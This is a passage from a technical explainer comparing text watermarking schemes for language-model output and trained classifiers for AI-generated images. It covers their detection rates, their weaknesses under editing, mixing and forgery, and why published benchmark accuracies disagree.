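The definition averages over all the keys a company might have chosen, but the company may use one key for months. With a single key, plain Gumbel-max sampling always gives the same output for the same prompt. If a thousand people ask a model in the same words to name a boat, they all get the same name. With a different key, they would all get another name, and across all keys each name would come up with the probability the model assigns it. The scheme therefore meets the definition, but people get less variety than they would without it.

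The definition also covers only one token at a time. Computer code often repeats the same few tokens, and a watermarking program that reuses the same random numbers after each repetition makes the same choice again. Each token then has the right probability, but the answer as a whole is too repetitive. Sander and colleagues therefore distinguish single-token distortion-freeness from the stricter single-sequence kind. A program can achieve single-sequence distortion-freeness by drawing ordinary random numbers whenever a window recurs, but tokens chosen this way carry no watermark.

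Anthropic cites two tests by Google DeepMind as evidence that the watermark doesn't harm quality. In one, Gemini users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally well. In the other, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference. Both tests are good evidence about single answers, but they probably wouldn't reveal a loss of variety across many answers to the same question, because users don't see the answers other people get.

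To restore variety, a program has to mix in randomness that doesn't come from the key, and this weakens the watermark. The newer systems differ mainly in how they add this randomness.

### OpenAI's entropy budget

OpenAI announced its system, textGrain, in October 2026. It limits the key's influence with an entropy budget, β, the share of each token's entropy that the key may remove. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the procedure.

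At each position, the key and the window sort the vocabulary into *B* blocks and fill a table of *B* rows and *m* columns with random numbers, *C*(*b*, *j*). The program adds up the model's probabilities within each block. It then looks for a second table, π, that makes

Σ π(*b*, *j*) *C*(*b*, *j*)

as large as possible under three conditions. Each row of π must add up to the probability of its block, each column must add up to 1/*m*, and the mutual information between rows and columns must not exceed β*H*. *H* is the entropy of the next token, and mutual information measures how much knowing the column reduces uncertainty about the block. The key selects one column. Using fresh random numbers, the program draws a block according to that column, then a token from the block according to the model's probabilities.

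A table with two blocks and two columns shows how the budget works. Each block here contains one token with a probability of 50%.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Block B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The program writes the token from block A with a probability of 80% if the key selects column 1 and 20% if it selects column 2. The two columns are equally likely, so the average probability is still 50% and the scheme is distortion-free. Once the column is fixed, the entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, which uses a budget of 28%. With a budget of 100%, the two entries of 0.10 could be zeros, and the key would then determine the token.

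The detector finds each token's block, looks up the random number in that block's row and the selected column, and adds up scores as for Gumbel-max sampling. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of psychology passages of 400 tokens. Detection was "substantially lower" for content with less freedom in word choice, such as mathematics.

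Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied how strong textGrain's watermark must be for any test to detect it. They assumed that editing leaves the watermark in a share *n*^(−*p*) of a text's *n* tokens. The probability that the language model departs from its most likely token is about *n*^(−*q*), so a larger *q* means more predictable text. They proved that, with a fixed number of columns, a test can distinguish very long watermarked texts from unmarked ones if *p* + *q* is below 1/2, and that no test can if it is above. For plain Gumbel-max sampling, the boundary is 2*p* + *q* = 1.

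The boundaries coincide when the model has plenty of choice (*q* = 0) and differ when it has little. Ignoring constants, detecting textGrain in an unedited text of 10,000 tokens requires the model to depart from its top choice about a hundred times, while detecting Gumbel-max sampling requires only a few departures. This comparison is slightly unfair to textGrain, because plain Gumbel-max sampling removes all variety across repeated answers. But Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a scheme that removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain isn't. They attribute textGrain's weaker detectability to the small number of columns rather than to the budget.

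OpenAI's method of adding up scores reaches the boundary when the number of columns is fixed. If the number of columns grows with the length of the text and the budget is large, it misses watermarks that a more elaborate test can find. Even with a fixed number of columns, its miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible rate as texts get longer. OpenAI could therefore improve its detector without changing the watermark, but this result is about very long texts and doesn't show how much detection would improve on a 200-token passage.

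### Meta's merged keys and Mistral's keyrings

Meta's TextSeal2 gets its variety by blending keyed numbers with fresh noise. It uses two keys. For each candidate token, the program converts the two keyed numbers to values on a bell curve, *G*₁ and *G*₂, and merges them into *G* = (*G*₁ + *G*₂)/√2. It then computes

*R̃* = Φ(ρ*G* + √(1 − ρ²) η)

where η is fresh noise and Φ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. Gumbel-max sampling proceeds with *R̃* in place of *R*. When ρ is 1, the keys determine the token completely, and when ρ is 0, the text carries no watermark.

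The previous version, TextSeal, flipped a coin at each position to decide which of its two keys to use. The detector has no record of the coin flips, so it has to average the scores from both keys, one of which is pure noise. At an even split, this weakens the signal relative to the noise by a factor of √2, so the detector would need twice as many tokens to compensate. Merging the keys avoids this loss because every token depends on the merged value, which the detector can recompute.

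TextSeal2 also handles speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check together. The large model keeps some and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement has to follow different probabilities, and it was hard to mark with earlier watermarks without slowing the model down. Replacement tokens made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments. TextSeal2 continues the race from where the drafted tokens stopped, so the replacement depends on the same keys. Sander and colleagues compared the systems on 200-token answers from one model, using settings that gave equal variety and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

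| System | Detected with ordinary decoding | Detected with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary decoding, the margins of error are too wide to rank TextSeal2 above textGrain or SynthID-Text, but TextSeal2's advantage under speculative decoding is large. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding raises textGrain's detection rate to 84% but produces about 5% fewer tokens per round.

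*Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the design that Mistral, a French AI company, released in December 2026. Keyrings is the watermark and TextOrca is the detector. For each request, the program picks one of several secret keyrings at random and uses its keys for Gumbel-max sampling, so the same request can produce a different answer for each keyring. The program can optionally mix in fresh noise, much as TextSeal2 does.

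Using many keyrings makes detection harder, just as giving each customer a separate image watermark does. A detector that tried 64 keyrings would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 64,000 per attempt to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. TextOrca groups tokens by probability, gives the groups different weights, and conservatively estimates how often unmarked text would score as high. Mistral had a proof-checking program verify the method's guarantees.

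### Comparing the detection rates

Mistral, Meta and OpenAI have each compared their own text watermark with others. Mistral reports that Keyrings detects 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 detect with a similar loss of variety in the text. In Meta's comparison, TextSeal2 came at or near the top. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents give no figures for this.

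This can happen without anyone cheating, because detection depends on the model, the prompts, the temperature and how much variety the designer wants to keep, and a company naturally tunes its system for its own conditions. For example, Sander and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Chen and colleagues, with a smaller model and different prompts, detected it in 71.8% of texts of the same length at the same false positive rate. This 17-point gap is far larger than the difference between the leading systems in Meta's test with ordinary decoding.

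OpenAI's 80% detection rate for psychology passages isn't comparable with Mistral's 91–95%, because it was measured on somewhat shorter passages and at ten times the false positive rate. A stricter threshold substantially lowers detection in short texts. For SynthID-Text, Chen and colleagues found that lowering the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% cut detection from 71.8% to 50.3%. Anthropic's explanation of the Claude watermark gives no detection rates.

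### Text that leaves little choice

All these schemes hide the watermark in choices between tokens, so they fail where the model has no real choice. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out programming, where the next token is often close to certain. OpenAI built textGrain partly on their work. Anthropic also lists code as difficult material, along with short passages and factual statements, although a program's comments leave more room for a watermark than its instructions do.

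Better engineering can recover only part of this loss. Sander and colleagues proved that a distortion-free watermark can't provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. Two hundred tokens at 0.08 bits each contain 16 bits. If the watermark can use only 28% of them, it provides about 4.5 bits of evidence. Unwatermarked text would produce evidence that strong by chance about 1 time in 22, which is too often for a school to accuse a student on that basis.

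Chen and colleagues get a somewhat stronger signal from the same text by marking tokens in pairs. If each token contributes a small entropy *h*, the signal from *T* separate tokens is proportional to *h*√*T*. Half as many pairs, each with an entropy of about 2*h*, give 2*h*√(*T*/2), which is √2 times larger. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, pairing raised the detection rate of SynthID-Text from 50.3% to 73.2%. However, pairing takes extra computation because the model has to predict what would follow each of several possible first tokens.

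Proofreading is also a low-entropy task, even though the model writes out the whole text again. When asked to correct only the grammar, it copies nearly every token from the original, so those tokens are close to certain. Anthropic says the few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports the company's warning that text may nevertheless test positive when Claude has only proofread, formatted or translated it. Both can be true because a long document with many corrections could contain enough choices to detect the watermark. In a translation, by contrast, the model chooses every word. An essay could therefore test positive if a student wrote it in Polish and had Claude translate it into English.

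### Edited and mixed text

The other built-in weakness is that editing makes the watermark harder to detect. In OpenAI's tests on textGrain passages of 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

The decline is so steep because the keyed numbers at each position depend on the preceding tokens, so changing one token also spoils the scores of the next few. If the window is three tokens long, a position keeps its signal only when its own token and the three before it are unchanged. Random changes to 10% of the tokens leave 0.9⁴, or about two thirds, of the positions intact. Changes to 25% leave 0.75⁴, or about one third. If scores follow a bell curve and all passages start with equally strong watermarks, a detector with a 1% false positive rate and a 92% detection rate would detect about 55% of passages after 10%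 of the tokens are changed, and about 13% after 25% are changed. These figures are close enough to OpenAI's to suggest that spoiled windows account for most of the loss.

A shorter window would make the watermark more robust, but it would also recur more often, reducing variety, and make the pattern easier for outsiders to work out.

*EntroBench* (2026), a set of tests for text watermarks, found that common user behaviour can substantially degrade a watermark's signal even when users aren't trying to evade detection. Deliberate rewriting does more damage, and researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark. Goedecke (2026) takes a similar view in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but says it is arguable whether the resulting text still counts as AI-generated.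 That argument is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but much less convincing if another model did.

Mixing marked and unmarked text weakens the signal, even if the marked text isn't edited. If a student pastes 200 watermarked tokens from a model into an essay, with an average score of 1.5 per token as in the third row of the first table, those tokens alone score 7.1 standard deviations above unmarked text. In an essay of 800 tokens the figure falls to 3.5, and in one of 2,000 tokens to 2.2, just below the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. A detector could test each paragraph separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If the whole essay tests positive, the result doesn't show which part came from the model. Mistral warns in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* that its detector may flag an entire document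 because of one generated portion.

### Forged marks

A text with a forged watermark tests positive even though the model didn't write it, or someone changed its meaning afterwards. Anyone who obtains the key can forge a watermark easily by choosing words that score well. Without the key, a forger might study many watermarked texts to infer which words the key tends to favour after which others. The simplest method, which requires no knowledge of the watermark, is to take a long passage that a model wrote and insert a "not" or change a name. A few altered words barely reduce the score, so the altered passage still tests positive.

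Someone who forges a watermark has a different motive from someone who removes one. A politician might want a genuine leaked letter to look AI-generated, and a troublemaker might want a threat to look like the output of a particular company's model.

Forgery makes a positive result less reliable than the stated false positive rate suggests, because that rate covers only chance matches. Suppose 2% of the passages people submit carry a genuine watermark, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result is then correct 95% of the time. If forgers have put a working watermark on 1% of the other passages, about 1.1% of those passages test positive instead of 0.1%, and a positive result is correct only 64% of the time. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because forged watermarks score as high as genuine ones. Even if it eliminated all chance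 matches, a positive result would be correct only 66% of the time.

### Who can use the detector

Anyone can now check a picture for Google's watermark, but the public can't test for most text watermarks. OpenAI considers applications for access from researchers and expert organisations case by case. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company gave the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as one reason for restricting access. Anthropic promised in August 2026 to offer a detection service soon. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark in late November. Mistral opened a public checking page on 2 December, along with a service for software developers. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle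 to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "disappointed" at the lack of effective public detection tools.

One reason to restrict access to a detector is that attackers can use it to refine their text. Someone with unlimited access can change a few words, test the passage again and keep the changes that lower the score. A forger can use the same method to raise the score. Hiding the exact score and limiting the number of queries slow both attacks. OpenAI's concern about errors is also fair, because people would submit many short, edited and mathematical texts to an open detector, which performs poorly on them, and may treat its answer as final.

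But people can still rely on a restricted detector, and the person under suspicion can't check the result. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's analysis, points out that only the company with the secret key can run its test and that nobody can confirm the result independently. Outsiders also can't measure the false positive rate on the kinds of text that matter to them, such as essays by people writing in a second language. For a system that could affect grades and jobs, this seems more serious than the small advantage a public detector would give attackers, who can already reword a text without one.

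Meta's TextSeal2 offers a possible compromise by letting a company publish one of the two keys and keep the other secret. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, and the company can run the full test in disputed cases. Text forged with only the public key would score high on that key but no higher than ordinary text on the secret one, so the full test could expose the forgery. The public key would still help people remove the watermark, and the weaker test would need longer passages.

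Even if every company made its detector public, someone with an anonymous passage would still have to know which one to use. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to check a passage with a hundred detectors. If each detector had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, a passage written by a person would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and would then miss many of the shorter watermarked passages.

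## Training a classifier to recognise generated images

A trained classifier is a program that learns from thousands of labelled examples to turn an image into a score. It relies on traces that image generators leave by accident, so people can use it on images without a watermark. The drawback is that its error rate can only be found by testing, whereas a formula roughly gives the error rate of a program that counts matching bits in a watermark. Tests published in 2026 put the average accuracy of such classifiers between 37.5% and 97.2%.

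To build a classifier, a team collects genuine and generated images and removes any differences between the two sets that are unrelated to generation. The team then chooses which image features the classifier will receive, trains the classifier, and tests it on images from unseen generators (those with no images in the training data).

### Collecting images without giveaways

Many teams start from GenImage, which combines photographs of 1,000 subjects, from bird species to vehicles, with images of the same subjects from eight generators. By convention, a team trains its classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tests it on images from the other seven generators, which it was not trained on. During training, the classifier gives each image a probability *p* of being generated. The penalty is −log *p* for a generated image and −log(1 − *p*) for a genuine one, and the training program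 adjusts the classifier step by step to lower the average penalty.

A classifier can lower its training penalty by using any difference between the generated images and the photographs, and if it relies on one unrelated to how the images were made, it has learned a shortcut. In GenImage, the photographs are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which leaves faint block edges, while PNG compression discards nothing. A classifier can therefore do very well on GenImage by treating JPEG traces as a sign of a genuine photograph, but it would label nearly every fake as genuine on a platform that converts every upload to JPEG. Size can also become a shortcut if all the generated images are square and the photographs are not, as can subject matter if the fakes show dragons and the photographs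 show kitchens.

To check for the JPEG shortcut, researchers compress the generated test images as well, usually at quality 96 out of 100, as in *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026). This barely changes how an image looks, but it can greatly lower a detector's score. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 84.31% on GenImage for SAFE, a 2025 detector that relies on fine pixel detail. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.3%, which is chance, with the generated images compressed. The two papers may have used differently trained copies of SAFE, so compression may not explain the whole drop.

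Aligned-pair training matches each genuine photograph with a fake made from it, typically by reconstructing the photograph with a variational autoencoder (VAE), the pair of networks that a diffusion model uses to compress an image into a latent and turn the latent back into pixels. Because both images have the same scene, size and file format, the classifier can only learn to tell them apart by the trace the VAE leaves.

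Other generators leave different traces, so Li and colleagues made a second kind of fake by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height and enlarging it again with SRGAN, a GAN that fills in plausible detail. A classifier trained on the VAE fakes did better on images from diffusion models, and one trained on the SRGAN fakes did better on images from GANs. Training one classifier on both kinds produced a weaker compromise, apparently because adjustments that helped with one kind often did not help with the other or made results on it worse. They got better results by training two classifiers separately, freezing them and training a small network to combine their evidence. Across 18 generators, the combination averaged 94.6%, against 91.0% for the VAE classifier alone and 88.3% for the SRGAN classifier alone.

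### Traces in the pixels

Image generators usually work on a coarse grid and enlarge it, and this upsampling leaves traces. One way to double the length of a row of values is to put a zero after each value and let the network smooth the result. A uniformly grey row of 8, 8, 8, 8 becomes 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0. Perfect smoothing would turn this into a row of 4s, but a learned filter that is slightly off might produce 4.1, 3.9, 4.1, 3.9. This ripple is too faint to see, but it appears in the Fourier transform as a peak at the highest frequency the grid can represent.

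The same happens with any picture. If *X*(*k*) is the strength of frequency *k* in a row of *N* values, the row with inserted zeros has the spectrum

*Y*(*k*) = *X*(*k* mod *N*), for *k* = 0, …, 2*N* − 1

The original frequency spectrum therefore appears twice, and smoothing weakens the unwanted copy without quite erasing it. The remnant tends to fall in the same part of the spectrum whatever the image shows, so a classifier given the spectrum can learn to recognise it.

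Other networks enlarge a grid by repeating each value, so every block of 2 by 2 pixels begins as a single number. Later layers change the four pixels, but the pixels stay more closely related than four neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The detector NPR (neighbouring pixel relationships) subtracts one pixel in each block from the others and trains a small network on the differences. The subtraction also removes most of the subject matter, which makes it harder for the network to learn shortcuts based on what the images show.

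Both methods depend on tiny differences between adjacent pixels. Resizing blends those pixels and compression discards fine detail, so the traces may be gone by the time an image has circulated online. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested NPR on Chameleon, a collection of photographs and realistic generated images from public websites. NPR labelled almost every image as real, so it recognised 99.9% of the photographs but caught only 4.6% of the fakes.

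DIRE, short for diffusion reconstruction error, uses a diffusion model as a measuring instrument. The program turns an image *x* into noise, lets the model turn the noise back into an image *R*(*x*), and computes

DIRE(*x*) = |*x* − *R*(*x*)|

for every pixel. A diffusion model should reproduce the kind of image it generates more closely than a photograph, so generated images should give smaller differences. DIRE trains a classifier on the resulting map of differences, although some detectors use errors of this sort without any training. Like checking for a Tree-Ring watermark, this is slow. Li and colleagues also point out that the result can depend on which model does the reconstructing. If the image came from a very different generator, the model may reconstruct it as poorly as a photograph.

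### Embeddings from large vision models

UnivFD, published in 2023, took a simpler approach. It passes the image through CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting embedding *q*:

*s* = *w* · *q* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* but leaves CLIP unchanged. This helps with unseen generators because a network trained from scratch on one generator tends to learn that generator's traces and classify everything else as genuine. CLIP's embedding already describes many kinds of images, and a linear classifier has too few adjustable numbers to learn many peculiarities of a single generator.

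UnivFD does poorly on images from the internet, but linear classifiers that use newer encoders do much better. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from GenImage and tested them on Chameleon and three other collections of online images. UnivFD averaged 62%. A linear classifier averaged 90% with the Perception Encoder, which also learned from captions, and 94% with DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Neither classifier contained anything designed for detecting fakes, but both beat every specialised detector in the comparison, the best of which, DDA, averaged 85%.

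The likely explanation is that the newer encoders learned from web pages that already contained many AI-generated images, often with captions that identified them. Zhou and colleagues compared the fakes in Chameleon with a list of phrases. The closest phrase was "modern design" for the original CLIP, from 2021, and "AI generated" for the Perception Encoder. They also compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same design. The one trained on web images caught 89.5% of Chameleon's fakes, while the one trained on satellite images caught 12.1%. However, the satellite version was trained without ordinary pictures of any kind, real or generated, so its lack of exposure to generated images may not explain the whole gap. Still, the two results together make the explanation quite plausible.

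The encoder's training data can therefore include images from a generator that the classifier was not trained on. Tests on such generators may overstate how well the method will work on one released after the encoder was trained. Zhou and colleagues still found useful transfer to newer commercial generators, where their three main encoders averaged 86% to 91%, but DINOv3 scored 86% on this set, down from 94% on online images.

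### PE-SMP and its prototypes

In November 2026, Guo and colleagues published PE-SMP (Perception Encoder, spherical multi-prototype), which replaces the linear classifier with a more elaborate one. They scaled each embedding to length 1, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. For each of GenImage's 1,000 subjects, they averaged the genuine and generated images separately and measured the angle between the two averages. These angles were consistently larger than those between the averages of random halves of the same images. Part of the shift from genuine to generated had the same direction for all subjects. The rest was more similar among related subjects, such as different birds, than among unrelated ones.

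PE-SMP uses this structure by comparing an image mainly with similar images. A clustering program first sorts 4,096 training images into 16 groups, called visual contexts, according to their embeddings. Each context has a centre *c*ᵢ, with a real prototype *r*ᵢ on one side and a fake prototype *f*ᵢ on the other:

*r*ᵢ = unit(*c*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ)  and  *f*ᵢ = unit(*c*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ)

Here "unit" means scaling to length 1. The offset *e*ᵢ combines a shift shared by all contexts with an adjustment for this context, and the classifier learns both.

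To score an image, the program takes its embedding *q* and rotates it slightly to get *z*. A small network determines the rotation, which can't exceed 30°. The program then measures how much closer *z* is to the fake prototype than to the real one in each context:

Δᵢ = angle(*z*, *r*ᵢ) − angle(*z*, *f*ᵢ)

The score is a weighted average of these differences, in which the contexts most similar to the image count most:

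*s* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ Δᵢ, where *g*ᵢ = exp(8 *c*ᵢ · *q*) / Σⱼ exp(8 *c*ⱼ · *q*)

The program flags the image if *s* is zero or more. Suppose there were only two contexts, one mostly birds and one mostly cars, and a picture of a heron had a similarity *c*ᵢ · *q* of 0.9 to the first and 0.7 to the second. The weights would be 0.83 and 0.17. If the picture were 6° closer to the fake prototype than to the real one in the bird context, but 3° closer to the real prototype in the car context, its score would be 0.83 × 6 − 0.17 × 3, or about 4.5°, and the program would flag it. Training pushes generated images above 5.7° (0.1 radians) and genuine ones below −5.7°, so if the heron picture were generated, training would still push its score higher.

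Guo and colleagues trained PE-SMP only on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 set and tested it on seven benchmarks. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with genuine and generated images weighted equally. The last column shows the best result among 11 other detectors on each benchmark, and its bottom row shows the best average achieved by any single one of them.

| Benchmark | Source of the generated images | PE-SMP | Linear classifier on the same embeddings | Best other detector |
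|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Eight older generators | 98.62 | 96.53 | 99.62 |
| Chameleon | Online art communities | 96.07 | 71.54 | 79.20 |
| CommunityAI | Online art communities | 96.66 | 78.53 | 82.83 |
| SocialRF | Social media | 95.03 | 84.15 | 67.78 |
| WildRF | Social media | 98.29 | 91.22 | 74.03 |
| AIGI-Holmes | Ten recent generators | 99.65 | 98.00 | 92.99 |
| AIGI-Now | Nine recent generators | 95.98 | 96.56 | 82.74 |
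| Average | | 97.19 | 88.08 | 73.31 |

On the four collections of images from online communities and social media, 40 of the 44 results for the other detectors lie between 46% and 75%, while PE-SMP stays above 95%. Its average is 24 points above the next detector's, but the main comparison leaves out the strongest simple alternatives. A linear classifier on the same embeddings averages 88.08%, which cuts the lead to 9 points. Zhou and colleagues report results for their DINOv3 classifier that average about 94% on the same seven benchmarks. Guo and colleagues obtained only 64% to 70% from linear classifiers on DINOv3, but they used smaller versions of the encoder.

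Most of PE-SMP's gain over the linear classifier comes from a better threshold rather than a better ranking of images. Like the AUROC, average precision doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is similar for the two: 98.98% for the linear classifier and 99.71% for PE-SMP. But when each uses its own threshold, the linear classifier wrongly flags 22.65% of genuine images, while PE-SMP wrongly flags only 3.58%.

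PE-SMP's threshold is sensitive to the design settings. With 64 contexts instead of 16, accuracy on Chameleon drops from 96.07% to 73.87%, although average precision hardly changes. Lowering the rotation limit from 30° to 20° reduces accuracy to 88.00%. The published settings did best on Chameleon, which is also one of the test sets. If the researchers chose them for that reason, the 97.19% is somewhat optimistic.

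Even if the reported accuracy is right, a platform would wrongly flag many genuine images. PE-SMP's average true positive rate is 97.95%. On the example platform, where 2,000 of 100,000 images are generated, it would flag 1,959 of the generated images and about 3,500 genuine ones. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are generated, would be 36%.

### Why published accuracies disagree

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detection methods, in 23 released versions, the way many fact-checkers and platforms would use them, without retraining or adjusting the threshold. They used balanced samples from 12 datasets, which together contained 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best detector averaged 75.0%, or 78.0% without two of its released versions, and the worst averaged 37.5%.

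Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared 12 detectors on images from 33 generators in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (November 2026). Their detector, FOX, uses a version of DINOv3 that they adapted to the task. It had the highest average accuracy, 89.7%, but no detector did better than 76.4% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

| Test | Training of the detectors | Highest average accuracy | Notable low result |
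|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images | 97.2% (PE-SMP) | Most others at 46–75% on online images |
| Ren and colleagues | As released | 75.0% | Worst detector at 37.5% |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Seven as released, five on newer images | 89.7% (FOX) | No detector above 76.4% on GPT-Image-2 |

These results don't contradict each other, because the other two comparisons don't include PE-SMP and its seven benchmarks don't include GPT-Image-2. PE-SMP might do well on GPT-Image-2, but its score on older generators isn't evidence that it would.

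Detectors' average scores on a benchmark depend heavily on which generators it includes. Ren and colleagues found that detectors averaged 87% on ProGAN, an early GAN, and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% on Midjourney v7 and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. The lowest figures presumably count only generated images, most of which the detectors mistook for real ones. Detector rankings also change between datasets. SAFE scored 99.8% on one dataset and 3.2% on another, and the correlation between rankings on pairs of datasets ranged from 0.87 down to 0.01.

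A detector's training data can matter more than its design. Ren and colleagues tested three versions of a detector called AIDE that differed only in their training images. On a collection of recent generators, the best and worst versions scored about 50 points apart. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained a detector called RINE on newer images, its average accuracy rose from 59.6% to 75.2%. Retraining another detector, B-Free, in the same way didn't help (87.1% before, 86.7% after), so newer training images improve accuracy only if the old ones were limiting it.

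Some of the disagreement comes from how the images were processed before the test. Half of the generated images in the AIGI-Now benchmark are ordinary. The other half show surreal scenes, and these images and the genuine ones grouped with them were processed to disrupt pixel traces. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the CLIP-based detector C2P-CLIP fell from 89.57% on the ordinary half to 75.90% on the processed half. PE-SMP rose from 94.58% to 97.38%, probably because it can use the content of the surreal scenes. Clean-image benchmarks leave out heavier editing and deliberate evasion, which are harder tests.

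The threshold can also cause part of a detector's drop in accuracy on a new generator. Suppose a detector scores photographs between 0.05 and 0.25 and the new generator's images between 0.30 and 0.45. The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses every fake, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 50%. Something similar happened to FOX on Firefly, where it had an AUROC of 0.90 but an accuracy of 58.7%. On GPT-Image-2, FOX had an AUROC of 0.907 and an accuracy of 76.3%, so a better threshold would probably help there too. However, a team needs images from the new generator to find a better threshold, and it may not have enough of them when the generator has just come out.

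Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. On images from FLUX.2 Klein, a Black Forest Labs generator, FOX had an AUROC of 0.536, which is close to chance at any threshold. DeFake, a much weaker detector overall, reached 0.865 on the same images, so anyone choosing between the two by their averages would have picked the worse one for this generator.

### Face swaps and local edits

A face swap replaces one person's face in a photograph or video frame with someone else's and leaves the rest unchanged. Ren and colleagues excluded face swaps from their benchmark because most of the picture is still genuine, and methods for detecting face swaps and fully generated images may not be interchangeable. The UniversalFakeDetect benchmark includes some face swaps from an older collection. Guo and colleagues report results on it for 11 detectors trained on images generated entirely by ProGAN. Accuracy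 on the face swaps ranged from 54% to 97%, with PE-SMP at 93%. FreqNet, a frequency-based detector, scored highest, but it averaged only 54% in another benchmark of GAN and diffusion images. A detector's accuracy on fully generated images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on face swaps. The collection is also too old to show how well any of these detectors would handle current face-swapping tools.

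Local edits, such as an added weapon or a removed bystander, are hard to detect for classifiers that use a single embedding. Encoders divide an image into patches and produce a list of numbers for each. PE-SMP and some of the linear classifiers average these lists. If an edit covers 5% of the patches, the other 95% still look genuine, and the average moves only about a twentieth as far as it would for a fully generated image. This figure is rough because encoders also pass information between patches, but the effect appears in tests. Zhou and colleagues found that linear classifiers on four modern encoders caught 45% to 62% of locally edited images. Effort, a detector that did much worse than these classifiers on fully generated images from the internet, caught 77% to 80%.

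Li and colleagues trained their classifiers for this case by mixing each photograph *x* with its fake counterpart:

*x*_mixed = *M* × *x*_fake + (1 − *M*) × *x*

The mask *M* is 1 in the region that should be fake and 0 elsewhere. A mixed image counts as generated, so the classifier has to respond to a small fake region inside a genuine picture. On the same kind of edits that Zhou and colleagues used, the largest version reached 93.7%, compared with 86.6% for DDA, the aligned-pair detector that did well on online images, using the same encoder. The test was somewhat easier than real use because detectors of this kind often crop an image to its centre, and the researchers checked that the edited part of every test image was still visible after cropping.

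Many current editing tools leave no separate edited patch to find. Giakoumoglou and colleagues explain that a tool that follows written instructions may regenerate the whole image to make one local change. If someone asks it to remove a litter bin, the new picture looks the same apart from the bin, but every pixel has been regenerated. Programs designed to mark the altered region of such images perform near chance.

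It isn't obvious whether a detector should flag a photograph that has merely passed through a VAE, since it has a generator's traces but shows a real scene. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the linear classifier on DINOv3 flagged at most 8% of such photographs, while DDA flagged between 68% and 99.7%, depending on the VAE. Zhou and colleagues count the low figure as a weakness, which it is for someone who wants to know whether AI software has touched the file. But DDA's high figures could be the bigger problem for a newspaper that wants to know whether an event took place.

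### Retraining for new generators

Detectors become less accurate as new generators appear. In tests by Ren and colleagues, average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. A few detectors were still almost perfect on many recent generators, so the decline isn't inevitable, but a team can't assume its detector will be one of them.

Developers can update the detector for each new generator by collecting that generator's images and training again. With a frozen encoder this takes little compute, because they can store the embeddings and retrain only the small classifier on top. Retraining works only if the embeddings preserve the traces that the new generator leaves in its images. If they don't, developers have to switch to a newer encoder or train the old one further.

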